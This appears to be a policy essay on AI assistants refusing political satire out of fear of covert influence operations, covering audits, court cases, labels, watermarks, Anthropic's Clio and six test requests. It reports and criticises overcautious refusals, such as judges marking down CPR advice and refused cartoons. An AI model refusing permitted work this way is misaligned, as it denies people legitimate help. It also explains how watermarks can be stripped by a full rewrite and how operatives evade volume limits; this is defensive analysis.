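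The *SpecEval* audit found that OpenAI's models were comparatively good at presenting a range of political opinions and at refusing without lecturing the user, although GPT-4.1 did relatively badly on avoiding political manipulation. The evidence is fairly weak, since each rule had only 20 test questions and models judged the answers. In another part of the audit, the judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule literally asked for generic advice.

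Refusals that don't depend on whether a request is deceptive do very little to stop operatives. Suppose an assistant refuses 5 percent of the 10 million satire requests in the earlier example, more or less at random. It would refuse about 500,000 honest requests and 50 of the operatives' 1,000. The hypothetical classifier wrongly flagged about 100,000 honest requests and caught 900 of the operatives' requests.

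### Filters and bans

These tests mostly measure the model, but users may also encounter separate filters that screen requests and answers. The Oversight Board accessed its models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the services' extra filters, so people using a finished product may get more refusals than the Board counted. The Future of Free Speech compared 12 requests per model in the ordinary chat interface with the same requests sent by its software. It found no significant difference, which is reassuring, but the sample was small.

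Filters can hinder even people who only want to read political material. When SpeechMap chose its new judge, it tested the candidates on 100 answers to the requests that models most often refused, and required that the judge's own moderation system never block one. The judge only had to label the answers, but a filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish a researcher from an author. It might also mistake a satirist's mocking use of a hateful slogan for sincere use. None of these studies measured how often filters make that mistake.

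Wrongful bans are even harder for outsiders to study. A researcher can send a model thousands of test requests, but faking the months of history that lead a company to decide an account belongs to an operative is much harder. The company has the records, and to show that its account-level enforcement is accurate, it would need to publish how many accounts it closed for covert influence operations, how many of their holders appealed and how many accounts it restored.

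Even those numbers could be misleading, because a dissident who uses a false name may not appeal if doing so might require proof of identity. Many accounts could therefore have been closed by mistake even if few were restored. Independent reviewers would get a better measure by rereading a random sample of the closed accounts, including those whose holders never complained.

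## What refusals cost free expression

The fourth premise of the case for refusing is that a refusal does less harm to other people than it prevents. For the student, the harm from one wrong refusal (*C*) is small. She can draw the president herself, find a friend who draws better or try another assistant, and at worst she loses an afternoon.

Counting refusals understates the harm to free expression, because some people stop asking and some honest work never gets made. Refusals do the most harm to people who write in certain languages or come from certain countries. If "foreign influence" is a good enough reason to refuse to help with a cartoon, it is also a convenient accusation against anyone who draws one.

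### Lost work and self-censorship

Someone who can't draw or animate needs AI to make a video like Drew Ponder's. Satire also dates quickly, so a cartoon about this week's tariffs is of little use to a newspaper next month.

If one in ten of the people wrongly flagged by the hypothetical classifier gave up, about 10,000 pieces of satire would go unmade to block 900 requests from operatives. Most of those pieces would probably be mediocre, but most of the cartoons from the Tech and Tariffs campaign also drew little or no response. A company that treats the operatives' work as dangerous therefore can't consistently dismiss the honest satire as worthless.

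Refusals can also teach people to stop asking. A user whose first two requests for political jokes fail may not make a third, and the company has no record of the requests people decide not to make. Its false positives might even fall because the people it used to refuse have given up, and it might conclude that its classifier has improved. If the assistant explains a refusal by telling the student that her cartoon resembles foreign propaganda, she may drop the subject altogether.

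Account-level enforcement, the main alternative to refusing, can have a similar effect. A dissident who knows that a company looks for work reports about fake accounts may be afraid to upload a leaked report for translation. However, this affects far fewer people than a rule against satire would.

### Who bears the cost

The classifier's false positive rate of 1 percent is an average that can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 2 percent of honest requests are in Chinese, and that these make up half of the false positives because the classifier treats the language as a warning sign. It would then wrongly flag 25 percent of the honest requests in Chinese and about 0.5 percent of the rest, and the company could still report a false positive rate of 1 percent.

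Many of the people affected by refusals have strong reasons to want satire and few safe ways to make it. In December 2024, several young Kenyans disappeared after posting images that mocked President William Ruto, including AI-generated pictures of him in a coffin. One was Gideon Kibet, also called Kibet Bull, a cartoonist known for his silhouettes of Ruto. He and several others reappeared alive in early January 2025. Human rights groups blamed the security services, while the police denied involvement. An assistant might reasonably hesitate to make a picture of a living president in a coffin because some viewers could take it as a threat, but that concern would not justify refusing to make a silhouette.

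In August 2024, police in China detained Gao Zhen, an artist who had moved to the United States and was back on a visit. They suspected him of slandering the country's heroes and martyrs through satirical sculptures of Mao Zedong that he and his brother had made more than a decade earlier. The dissident in the opening example would need a pseudonym even if nobody objected to this month's cartoons, because police could still act on them years later.

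Democracies also punish cartoonists. In February 2025, India's government blocked the website of the Tamil magazine *Vikatan* over a cartoon of Prime Minister Narendra Modi in chains beside Donald Trump.

For people in this position, trying another assistant may not help. Many of the models in the Oversight Board's test were much less willing to criticise restrictive governments than permissive ones, and Chinese models are often worse. Drawing by hand is also risky, because a cartoonist's style can identify them. So *C* is much larger for the dissident than for the student, and a company that estimates it from the average American user will set it too low.

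### The data-centre dispute

The "foreign influence" label can hurt people even when no assistant refuses a request. In 2026, American investors and officials used it against opponents of AI data centres.

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and star of the television show *Shark Tank*, was backing Stratos, a 40,000-acre data-centre complex in Box Elder County, Utah. On 4 May, after protesters shouted "Shame!" at a packed meeting, the county commissioners left the room and approved the project's next step in a virtual vote (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled*). A week later, O'Leary said on Fox Business that his data scientists had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. The complaint in *Alliance for a Better Utah v. OLeary* (2026) identifies the supposed cells as Alliance for a Better Utah, a left-leaning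 nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy for Democratic candidates.

Both groups denied it. Gabrielle Finlayson of Elevate told NPR that nobody paid the firm to make content, "let alone any foreign government". The Alliance's communications director said O'Leary had claimed that the party was sending millions of dollars. But NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the Alliance's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years in the past decade.

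The Alliance also answered with jokes. It titled its statement *The only foreign interest in this data center is Kevin from Canada*, and it made a fundraising video that displayed a hammer and sickle while asking Utahns for donations. The group was pretending to be a Chinese front to ridicule the idea that it was one. A classifier that interprets requests literally could easily treat a request for that video as an admission of foreign ties, and an assistant without information about O'Leary's interview would probably fail to recognize the joke.

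On 25 June, O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that China funded the groups or people he had named. Fox apologised the next day. Todd Weiler, a state senator who had shared the claim, wrote "Oops. I was duped. Sorry everyone", according to KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over claims*.

By then the accusation had been circulating for more than six weeks. The two groups, Finlayson and the Alliance's founder, Joshua Kanter, sued O'Leary and Fox in July, alleging that Elevate had lost clients and that the Alliance's fundraising had suffered. Kanter called it "surreal" to have to deny publicly that they were foreign agents (KPCW, *Utahns sue O’Leary, Fox News over ‘smear campaign’*, 2026). In October a former director of the Alliance, Taylor Knuth, filed a second suit. He had left the group before the first interview and had written only a few posts about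 Stratos, but he says his job leads dried up (KSL, *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*). O'Leary's lawyer called the first suit a "cash grab" and noted that the groups had raised money off the remarks.

#### How far the accusation spread

Other powerful people shared O'Leary's view. In May, the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and blamed some of it on "foreign-sourced dark money". The fund manager Gavin Baker suggested on the *All-In* podcast that the Chinese Communist Party might be paying for a campaign. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of a House committee, then asked the FBI and two of Trump's technology advisers to brief lawmakers. Collins (2026) pointed out in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* that Republicans headed 55 percent of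 the opposition.

Independent researchers found little to support the larger claims. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said, "We haven't found much." He couldn't rule out that China had secretly paid influencers, but thought it had no need to because real people already held these opinions. In a Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities.

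OpenAI's report on the Data Center Bandwagon campaign came out during this argument. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) predicted that the report would fuel the accusations. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, tried to prevent that by telling reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate ..."

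In late August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. Their posts included cartoons of data-centre companies getting rich at the public's expense, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found that most of the accounts had no engagement.

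In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta complains that politicians were soon talking as if all 200,000 accounts in the network had been manufacturing opposition to data centres, although the 200 accounts made up only 0.1 percent of it. Her former team at Stanford analysed such networks for years, including six that targeted the 2022 American midterms. Those six posted 705,864 tweets, 84 percent of which received no likes. DiResta still thinks X was right to act against the accounts, but she worries that people will use them to dismiss real opponents, as some on the left did with "Russian bots" after 2016.

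Some suspicions were better supported than O'Leary's. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds small American groups that have begun to campaign against data centres and have helped to block them in one or two places. Catenacci (2026), in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center*, reports a similar link in Georgia, where a socialist party with ties to China aided a residents' coalition. Asking who funds such groups is legitimate. But a House committee subpoenaed one activist group, The People's Forum, for information about its donors as well as its foreign contacts. The group's director told Sundaram (2026), in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*, that the subpoena was an attack on free speech.

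A vague test makes such inquiries harder to limit. The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* urges state policymakers to separate organic debate from narratives that "originate in or are fueled by Beijing". The words "fueled by" extend the test beyond arguments that Beijing started to almost any argument, because a Chinese account could "fuel" a true story about electricity bills by reposting it. Industry groups have already counted posts that way. Their examples in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* include a message, posted by an account in Africa, that was based on *New York Times* reporting.

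The accusation did not silence the opposition. Utah's Senate president, a leading supporter of Stratos, lost his primary, and O'Leary scaled back the project. The accusation mostly harmed the few people he had named. But if an assistant refused to draw comic strips about data centres because Chinese operatives had requested some, it would apply O'Leary's reasoning to everyone who asked for one.

### A real protest with a fake host

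No evidence supported the accusation in the Utah case. In 2018, Facebook had good evidence of fake accounts but still took down the work of real people.

On 31 July 2018, Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour (Facebook, 2018). One of the pages, "Resisters", had created an event called "No Unite the Right 2 – DC" to protest against a white nationalist rally due in Washington in August. Five legitimate pages were co-hosting the event, about 2,600 users had expressed interest and more than 600 had said they would go. Facebook also disabled the event.

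Facebook's evidence included an Internet Research Agency account that had been an administrator of the Resisters page for seven minutes. Facebook said it could not confidently attribute the network to any group and didn't need to, because its rule prohibited the deception whoever was responsible. That was a sound reason to remove Resisters.

But organisers had been planning the protest itself since June, at first offline (WPSU, 2018). The coalition Shut It Down DC agreed that Resisters had created the event page, but said local people had filled it with their own messages, graphics and videos (DCist, 2018). April Goggans of Black Lives Matter DC feared that people would stay away because they thought a Russian bot was behind the protest. "Over the past 18 hours, we've been having to prove we exist," she said in CBS News' *Protest organizers upset that Facebook disabled their event's page*.

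Facebook contacted the five other hosts only after it had disabled the event. EFF (2018), a digital rights group, objected that the hosts had no chance to explain their part or dispute the supposed Russian connection. EFF recalled a better outcome in Egypt in 2010, when Facebook took down the page "We Are All Khaled Said" because its administrator used a false name, but restored it once another administrator stepped in. Activists later used the page to call for the protests of 25 January 2011, which began the uprising against Hosni Mubarak.

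Facebook could have removed the fake host of the Washington event and let the real hosts keep it. An AI company may face the same choice when several people share an account or a project and only one of them is an operative. A rule about behaviour won't protect the honest members if the company enforces it against the whole group instead of the person who broke it.

### What the law protects

#### Parody and foreign propaganda in the United States

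American law would give the student's cartoon strong protection from the government. The leading case, *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), began with a fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. A jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by such a parody without showing that it contained a false statement of fact, which the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court refused to let juries punish speech for being "outrageous" because they would tend to punish views they disliked.

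O'Leary's defence in Utah draws on the same idea. His lawyers argue that no "reasonable viewer" took his claims about China as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*). His case compares poorly with Hustler's, because the magazine printed a warning under its advertisement not to take it seriously, while the plaintiffs say O'Leary called his findings "irrefutable fact".

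The contractor is in a different position, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects speech. But American readers do, and their rights can extend to receiving foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court unanimously struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court reasoned that having to return the card would deter people, such as teachers without secure jobs, from requesting material that the government had condemned.

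*Lamont* is a good argument for letting Americans see CCTV's white eagle, but a weaker one for the father in Ohio, because nobody had disguised the foreign origin of Corliss Lamont's copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court has also been more tolerant of disclosure requirements than of obstruction. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), it allowed the government to classify three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain as "political propaganda" and require a disclosure about their source, partly because Americans could still show and watch them.

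The reasoning about the postcard applies equally to an assistant that makes users explain who they are before it draws a president.

#### Laws on deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos as Mr Reagan, posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and California's governor said such a video should be illegal. In September the governor signed two laws on deceptive election content.

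One law restricted the distribution of such content around elections. It allowed satire only with a label at least as large as the biggest other text on the screen, and in Kohls's video that label would have filled the whole frame. Kohls sued, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* a federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down under the First Amendment in August 2025. The same month, he struck down the second law, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, because a federal statute already shielded platforms from that kind of liability.

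The European Union requires a less intrusive label. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied to deepfakes since 2 August 2026, people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. If it is part of an "evidently" satirical or artistic work, they need only disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. The tariff cartoon would not need a label, because the Act defines a deepfake as something that would falsely appear authentic.

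Neither approach addresses the contractor's deception. Readers could see a "made with AI" label under his cartoon and still not know that the father in Ohio is invented.

#### Companies make their own choices

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. If ChatGPT refuses to draw Trump, the student can complain to OpenAI or go elsewhere, but she has no constitutional claim against the company. That changes if officials force the refusal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private businesses into suppressing speech. A congressman may ask OpenAI about Chinese campaigns, but an official who threatened to punish it for drawing cartoons about data centres would probably be breaking the law.

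Companies can still borrow standards from free-speech law. The Oversight Board, for example, has applied international human rights standards to a joke. In December 2020, an American user posted a version of the "two buttons" meme, in which a sweating cartoon character can't decide which button to press. A Turkish flag covered the character's face. The choices were that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it. Facebook removed the post as hate speech.

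In May 2021 the Board overturned the decision. A majority concluded that the user had repeated the two claims to mock the Turkish government for making both. Facebook had an exception for satire but had left it out of its public rules. The Board told Facebook to publish the exception and to give moderators enough time and local knowledge to recognise satire. An assistant has the same problem with the Utah video, where it must recognise that the hammer and sickle is a joke about an accusation.

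### Free expression also suffers from covert campaigns

A fair account of free expression must include the people operatives try to silence, such as Li Ying. If abuse drives a dissident off X, more speech is lost than when an assistant refuses to make the student's cartoon.

Covert campaigns harm listeners as well. People who want to know what their neighbours think about tariffs or electricity prices are misled by invented ones. Real campaigns also make false accusations easier to believe. O'Leary's story sounded plausible partly because China does run fake American accounts. Facebook would have had no reason to disable the Washington protest if nobody had set up Resisters. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) argues for sanctions on the contractors behind such work and the officials who order it, which would at least penalise the people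 responsible.

A refusal still leaves people free to write the satire themselves. It doesn't put anyone in prison or remove anything they have already published, and what happened to Gideon Kibet was surely worse. Calling every refusal "censorship" ignores that difference. The argument is weaker if all the leading assistants refuse the same things, especially once people do most of their writing and drawing through them. A refusal also leaves the contractor free to write his own satire, and he is paid to do it.

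An assistant protects dissidents from harassment by refusing to write it. An honest user loses little when an assistant won't produce personal abuse of Li Ying or 200 comments from imaginary neighbours, so the fourth premise is plausible for those requests. Refusing to produce a cartoon of the president does almost nothing to protect Li Ying, and it takes satire away from people like him.

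## Ways to respond, tested on six requests

Besides fulfilling or refusing a request, an assistant can write the piece without a deceptive part, or ask a question first. The company that runs the assistant can label what it makes, limit how much one user gets, close an account or warn social networks. These responses differ in what they prevent and whom they burden.

### What the assistant can do on its own

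Writing the piece as requested gives honest users what they need but does not stop anyone who would misuse it. Any harm falls on readers and the people mocked. This approach is acceptable for the tariff cartoon but not for personal abuse of a dissident, which hurts the dissident whoever posts it.

The assistant can also write the piece but decline to include one deceptive element. Suppose a user wants a mock news story that quotes a real senator and a shopkeeper who saw customs officers confiscate a toddler's toy truck. The assistant could make the senator's words too absurd to believe and give the shopkeeper a ridiculous name. The story would still be funny, and readers would be less likely to repeat it as fact.

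Some readers believe satire. *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, by Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, used 12 surveys of a panel of Americans over six months in 2019, covering 120 false political claims, 48 of them from satirical news. A fair number of people believed the satirical claims, though a smaller proportion than believed the other falsehoods. The researchers did not show anyone the satire itself, so some participants may have heard a claim from a friend who repeated it as news. They also note that written satire has fewer signs of humour than video, where an audience may laugh at the punchline. An assistant therefore needs to take more care with a mock article than with a cartoon.

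This response mostly burdens deadpan satirists, whose jokes depend on looking like real news. An operative can also undo it in a minute by pasting a believable quotation back into the story.

Asking a question before starting can prevent accidents. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask clarifying questions when it might misunderstand the task, though it rules out questions meant to test a user's intent. "Should the newspaper have a real name or an invented one?" is a good question because the answer changes the drawing.

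### Labels that readers can see

A label can show readers that a piece is satire, that AI made it, or that a government is behind it. The evidence is best for satire labels.

Garrett, Bond and Poulsen acknowledged in *Maybe you know that article is satire* (2019) that labelling satire may seem to weaken the joke, but called it the most effective way they knew to stop people from mistaking satire for fact. Garrett and Poulsen had found in experiments that labels identifying a story as its publisher's own humour worked better than warnings from fact-checkers or other users. One plausible reason is that "satire" explains why a story isn't true, which "false" doesn't.

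Other warnings may work better than those experiments suggested. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested warnings from a platform, other users, an AI and fact-checkers on 2,049 people. All four reduced trust in false information, the AI's slightly more than the others. This casts doubt on the idea that fact-checkers' warnings are ineffective, though it doesn't conflict with the finding that satire labels help.

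According to The Star's *It's no joke* (2022), some websites that spread misinformation call it satire to escape Facebook's and Instagram's limits on it. An assistant should therefore judge whether readers could recognise the joke, rather than rely on the user's claim that it is satire.

Labels about AI have a different effect. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, some of them labelled. In the first experiment, labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations on average; "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, the average reduction was 0.25, and a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said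 they would share or like a post.

The tariff cartoon isn't misleading in that way, so an AI label would do little good and could do some harm. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people doubt them whether or not they were true. The student could likewise lose credibility for using a drawing tool, even if her argument about tariffs was sound.

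Only a label about the source would correct the contractor's deception, and a platform can add one only after it discovers who runs the account. Even then, the label may not help much. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which labeling accounts as state media did not change how accurate Americans thought the accounts' tweets were. People usually did not notice the labels. A platform that knows the father in Ohio is invented would do better to remove the account.

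### Hidden marks and what survives reposting

AI companies also add marks that software can read. One kind is a signed note in a file's metadata that records how the file was made. The standard for these notes is called C2PA. Another kind is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the picture or text itself.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both metadata and watermarks for images. Metadata carries more information than a watermark, but uploads, resizing and screenshots can remove it. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because an image from ChatGPT may have lost both.

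Platforms often fail to label even marked images. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

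These audits checked whether images had visible labels, not whether their marks had survived. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that Instagram seemed to read one metadata format and LinkedIn another. Pinterest read both but missed the more complex version that Google used. Some images may therefore have kept their marks on platforms that did not check for them, a gap that should be fairly easy to fix.

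Checking a suspicious image by hand is also difficult. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 companies with AI generators. Seven appeared to have none, and only one of the other six companies had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. The Decoder reports that Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of authentication methods and found that only 20 could establish an item's origin with high confidence. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the European Commission has not found any single technique that meets the AI Act's standard, so companies have to combine several.

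Text is harder to mark than pictures. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words would work equally well, a random number normally determines which one the model uses. The watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices match the calculated numbers. A short comment contains too few choices for a reliable result, and a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

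However, two hundred comments of 15 words each come to 3,000 words, so an investigator who already suspected that they belonged together might get a clearer result by testing them all at once. The result would suggest that Claude helped write them, but not that one person requested them all.

Anthropic says nobody can trace the watermark to a person, organisation or conversation. This protects the dissident, but it also means the watermark can't connect the father in Ohio to the contractor. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a person's own article may also carry the watermark after Claude translates it. An opponent could therefore wrongly dismiss a dissident's translated essay as machine-made.

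### Limits, reviews and bans

A limit on volume makes it harder to flood a conversation. It also burdens advertising agencies and campaign volunteers, and an operative can get around it by opening more accounts. A company could reduce the burden by counting the invented speakers a user requests rather than all political writing. A cartoonist could then ask for forty versions of one joke without reaching the limit.

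Finding operatives who spread their work across accounts requires a wider view. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of conversations with Claude:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task.
2. Software groups conversations whose summaries have similar meanings.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description.
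4. The system arranges the groups under broader headings that staff can explore.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it tells the model to leave private details out of the summaries and descriptions. It also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model remove any group that still reveals private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups.

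Clio has weaker privacy protections when Anthropic uses it for safety investigations. Anthropic keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts. It has good reason to do so, since it must identify an account to ban it, but "privacy-preserving" describes Clio's research use much better than its use for enforcement.

In one investigation that closely resembled the cartoon problem, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff found that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt for sexual role-play. The content also broke the rules, but Anthropic said it removed the accounts for coordinating. Both cases show that a company can act on conduct that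 no single conversation reveals, although neither was a covert influence operation.

Anthropic's use of Clio before the 2024 American elections is less encouraging. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy prohibited at the time. Better detection made this broad rule more effective against ordinary campaigners. A company therefore needs to write a narrow rule before it builds powerful enforcement.

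Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine what a user intends, may miss sarcasm or recent news, and is of little use for finding rare behaviour. It could easily misread the Utah activists' hammer-and-sickle joke, and might never detect a careful contractor with one account. In one test it sorted conversations into the right topics 94 percent of the time, but the conversations were artificial and the test did not measure how well it finds operatives.

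Clio can also reveal mistakes made by a company's safety classifiers. The researchers compared its results with those of Anthropic's classifiers and found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and descriptions of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to look for wrongly flagged satire in the same way.

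Clio can produce false positives, so Anthropic does not close accounts solely because Clio has grouped them together. Employees review suspicious groups first. If the evidence is too weak for a ban, they can give a warning or restrict one feature, such as automated posting.

An AI company can do more damage to a campaign by sharing its findings with social networks than by banning the user, because the networks may remove operatives' accounts that already have followers. But if the company wrongly identifies a dissident as an operative and several networks accept its word, the dissident may lose every account in a week. The company should share the public posts and explain how confident it is, without handing over the user's conversations. Each network can then check its own evidence.

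### Three positions

#### Judge only the content

On this view, the assistant should help with satire unless the piece contains something objectionable, such as a believable fake quotation. The student and the dissident get the same answer without explaining who they are, and the company has no reason to search their histories. Outsiders can also send the same request from different accounts to check whether the company follows its rule.

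But a covert influence operation can consist entirely of content that is acceptable on its own. If a user uploads a work report about running fake accounts, the company would be unreasonable to ignore it just because the next cartoon the user requests is harmless. The position works for an assistant that sees only one request, but it is hard to defend for a company that knows much more.

#### Refuse political persuasion broadly

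A company whose assistant writes no political persuasion for anyone does not have to identify operatives, read private conversations or decide which governments deserve help. It also can't quietly favour one party's jokes over another's. If a few models came to write much of the world's political material, their biases could affect many countries at once, so there is some reason to keep them out of it, and people could still write their own.

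However, the company would still have to decide what counts as political. A joke about electricity bills or hospital staffing may or may not count, and wherever the company draws the line, it will favour someone. A broad refusal also favours people who can pay writers. CCTV has its own animators, and the contractor can use another model, but the dissident may have neither money nor colleagues. Anthropic tried a broad ban on advocacy and later dropped it.

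#### Help with single pieces and police accounts

Under the third position, the assistant writes individual pieces, and the company checks accounts, where most of the evidence is, for deception and coordination. Honest satirists get help, and the company can still stop an operative's other work.

This requires some surveillance of users, which is a drawback even if the company never bans anyone by mistake. People tell assistants things they would not post in public, and a government could demand the records or hackers could steal them. A company can reduce the danger by deleting records sooner, restricting access and searching for coordination instead of political opinions, but it can't remove the danger without giving up the method.

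Bans can also be opaque. An innocent user who is told only that their account "violated our policies" has no specific charge to answer. In a fair appeal, the company would name the rule and describe the alleged conduct, such as "writing comments for several invented people", though it need not reveal how it detected that conduct. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, with help from a person who understands the language and its political humour. The company should not demand proof of identity from people who may have good reason to hide it, and it should let users download their work while they wait.

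An explanation will sometimes help a real operative adapt, but a dissident who gets none may lose months of work.

Bias in attribution is harder to correct because its results can look like evidence for it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 account owners runs fake identities, whether they write in Chinese or English. If employees review 50,000 Chinese-language accounts and 5,000 English-language ones, they will find about 50 operatives in the first group and 5 in the second. Someone who saw only those totals might conclude that Chinese-language accounts were ten times as suspicious and review even more of them.

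Reviewing random samples in both languages would expose the error. The company could also hide the user's location and have reviewers assess conduct from a translation before anyone considers which state might be responsible. It can ban someone for running fake personas without naming a government. Attribution matters more when the company publishes a case, because the public accusation may affect others who hold similar views.

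The third position is the best of the three, as long as the company offers real appeals and tests its own accuracy. Without those safeguards, this position could hurt the dissident more than an occasional refusal would.

### Six requests

The positions give these answers:

| Request | Judge only the content | Refuse political persuasion | Help with pieces, police accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tariff cartoon | Draw it | Refuse | Draw it |
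| The same cartoon with Xi left out | Draw it | Refuse | Draw it |
| 200 short comments from invented Americans | Write them if each is acceptable | Refuse | Decline the batch and perhaps review the account |
| A fake newspaper front page | Draw an obvious parody | Refuse | Draw an obvious parody |
| A dissident's parody of a state broadcaster | Write it | Refuse | Write it |
| An agent posting satire from several accounts | Post it if each piece is acceptable | Refuse | Check who owns the accounts before posting |

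#### The cartoon, with and without Xi

The first request is easy unless the company refuses all political persuasion. The second adds an instruction to leave out Xi, which also appeared in a real campaign. Even if operatives were 30 times as likely as other people to give that instruction, it would raise the odds that the request came from an operative from 1 to 9,999 to only about 1 to 333. The company could reasonably count the instruction when reviewing an account that was already suspicious, but it would be a poor reason to refuse the cartoon or begin a review.

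#### Two hundred invented Americans

The third request gives much better evidence of intent because it specifies both the number of comments and who they should falsely appear to come from. It could still be innocent, since a teacher may want to show a class what fake grassroots support looks like, or a novelist may need a comment section for a chapter. Ten examples would probably be enough for either, and the assistant could write them as part of a lesson or a scene.

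The contractor could copy those ten, but he would have to make many more requests to get all 200. This is one of the few cases in which a limit on volume burdens operatives more than most honest people. If he kept asking for ten more, the company would have a good reason to review his account. Judging only the content works badly here because each of the 200 comments, such as "groceries cost too much", is acceptable on its own.

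#### The fake front page

A fake newspaper front page can deceive people even when no fake account spreads it. If it has a real newspaper's name, a realistic photograph and a believable headline about the president resigning, someone will probably share it as news. A small "satire" label at the bottom would not prevent this, since anyone could crop it off.

The assistant should put the joke where it is hard to remove. It could call the paper *The Daily Tariff*, draw the president as a caricature and write a headline about a trade war with the Moon. If the user insists on a believable page from a real newspaper, the assistant should decline that version. This decision requires no information about the user, so the company would gain little by reviewing the account.

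#### The dissident's broadcast

The parody of a state broadcaster also imitates a real news organisation, but the satire depends on that imitation. Suppose the dissident wants a script in which a solemn newsreader announces that citizens now have so much freedom that the government must store it for them. A rule against all imitation of broadcasters would block the script, although few viewers would mistake it for a real broadcast.

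The assistant should write the script and could suggest an altered logo in case people share short clips. It should not ask for the dissident's name or employer. The greater risk comes from the company's account review, which may flag a false name, a VPN and the name of a Chinese state broadcaster. A reviewer who reads the script would see that it ridicules the broadcaster, but an automated system might miss the sarcasm.

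### When the assistant does the posting

The last request differs because an agent can see how the user distributes the satire. When the contractor asks only for a cartoon, he doesn't have to mention that he will post it as a father in Ohio. If he tells an agent to post it, the agent may have to log in as that father, then as a nurse in Michigan and a retired farmer in Iowa. If it posts the cartoon from all three accounts, the agent itself takes part in the deception.

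Anthropic prohibits using agents to manage multiple accounts to evade detection or platform safeguards, or using them to create artificial likes or comments. By applying such a rule before it posts anything, an agent can prevent damage that a company discovering the scheme later could only try to limit. OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. A public post is also hard to reverse, because the user can't delete copies other people have made.

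Using several accounts doesn't prove that someone is running an influence operation. A college newspaper may have separate accounts for news, sport and humour, and an agency may post for ten clients who have all agreed to it. The agent should check whether the accounts disclose their connection or belong to different real people who authorised the posts. Either is acceptable, as is a dissident's single account under a pen name, but using three invented Americans to praise one another's cartoons is not.

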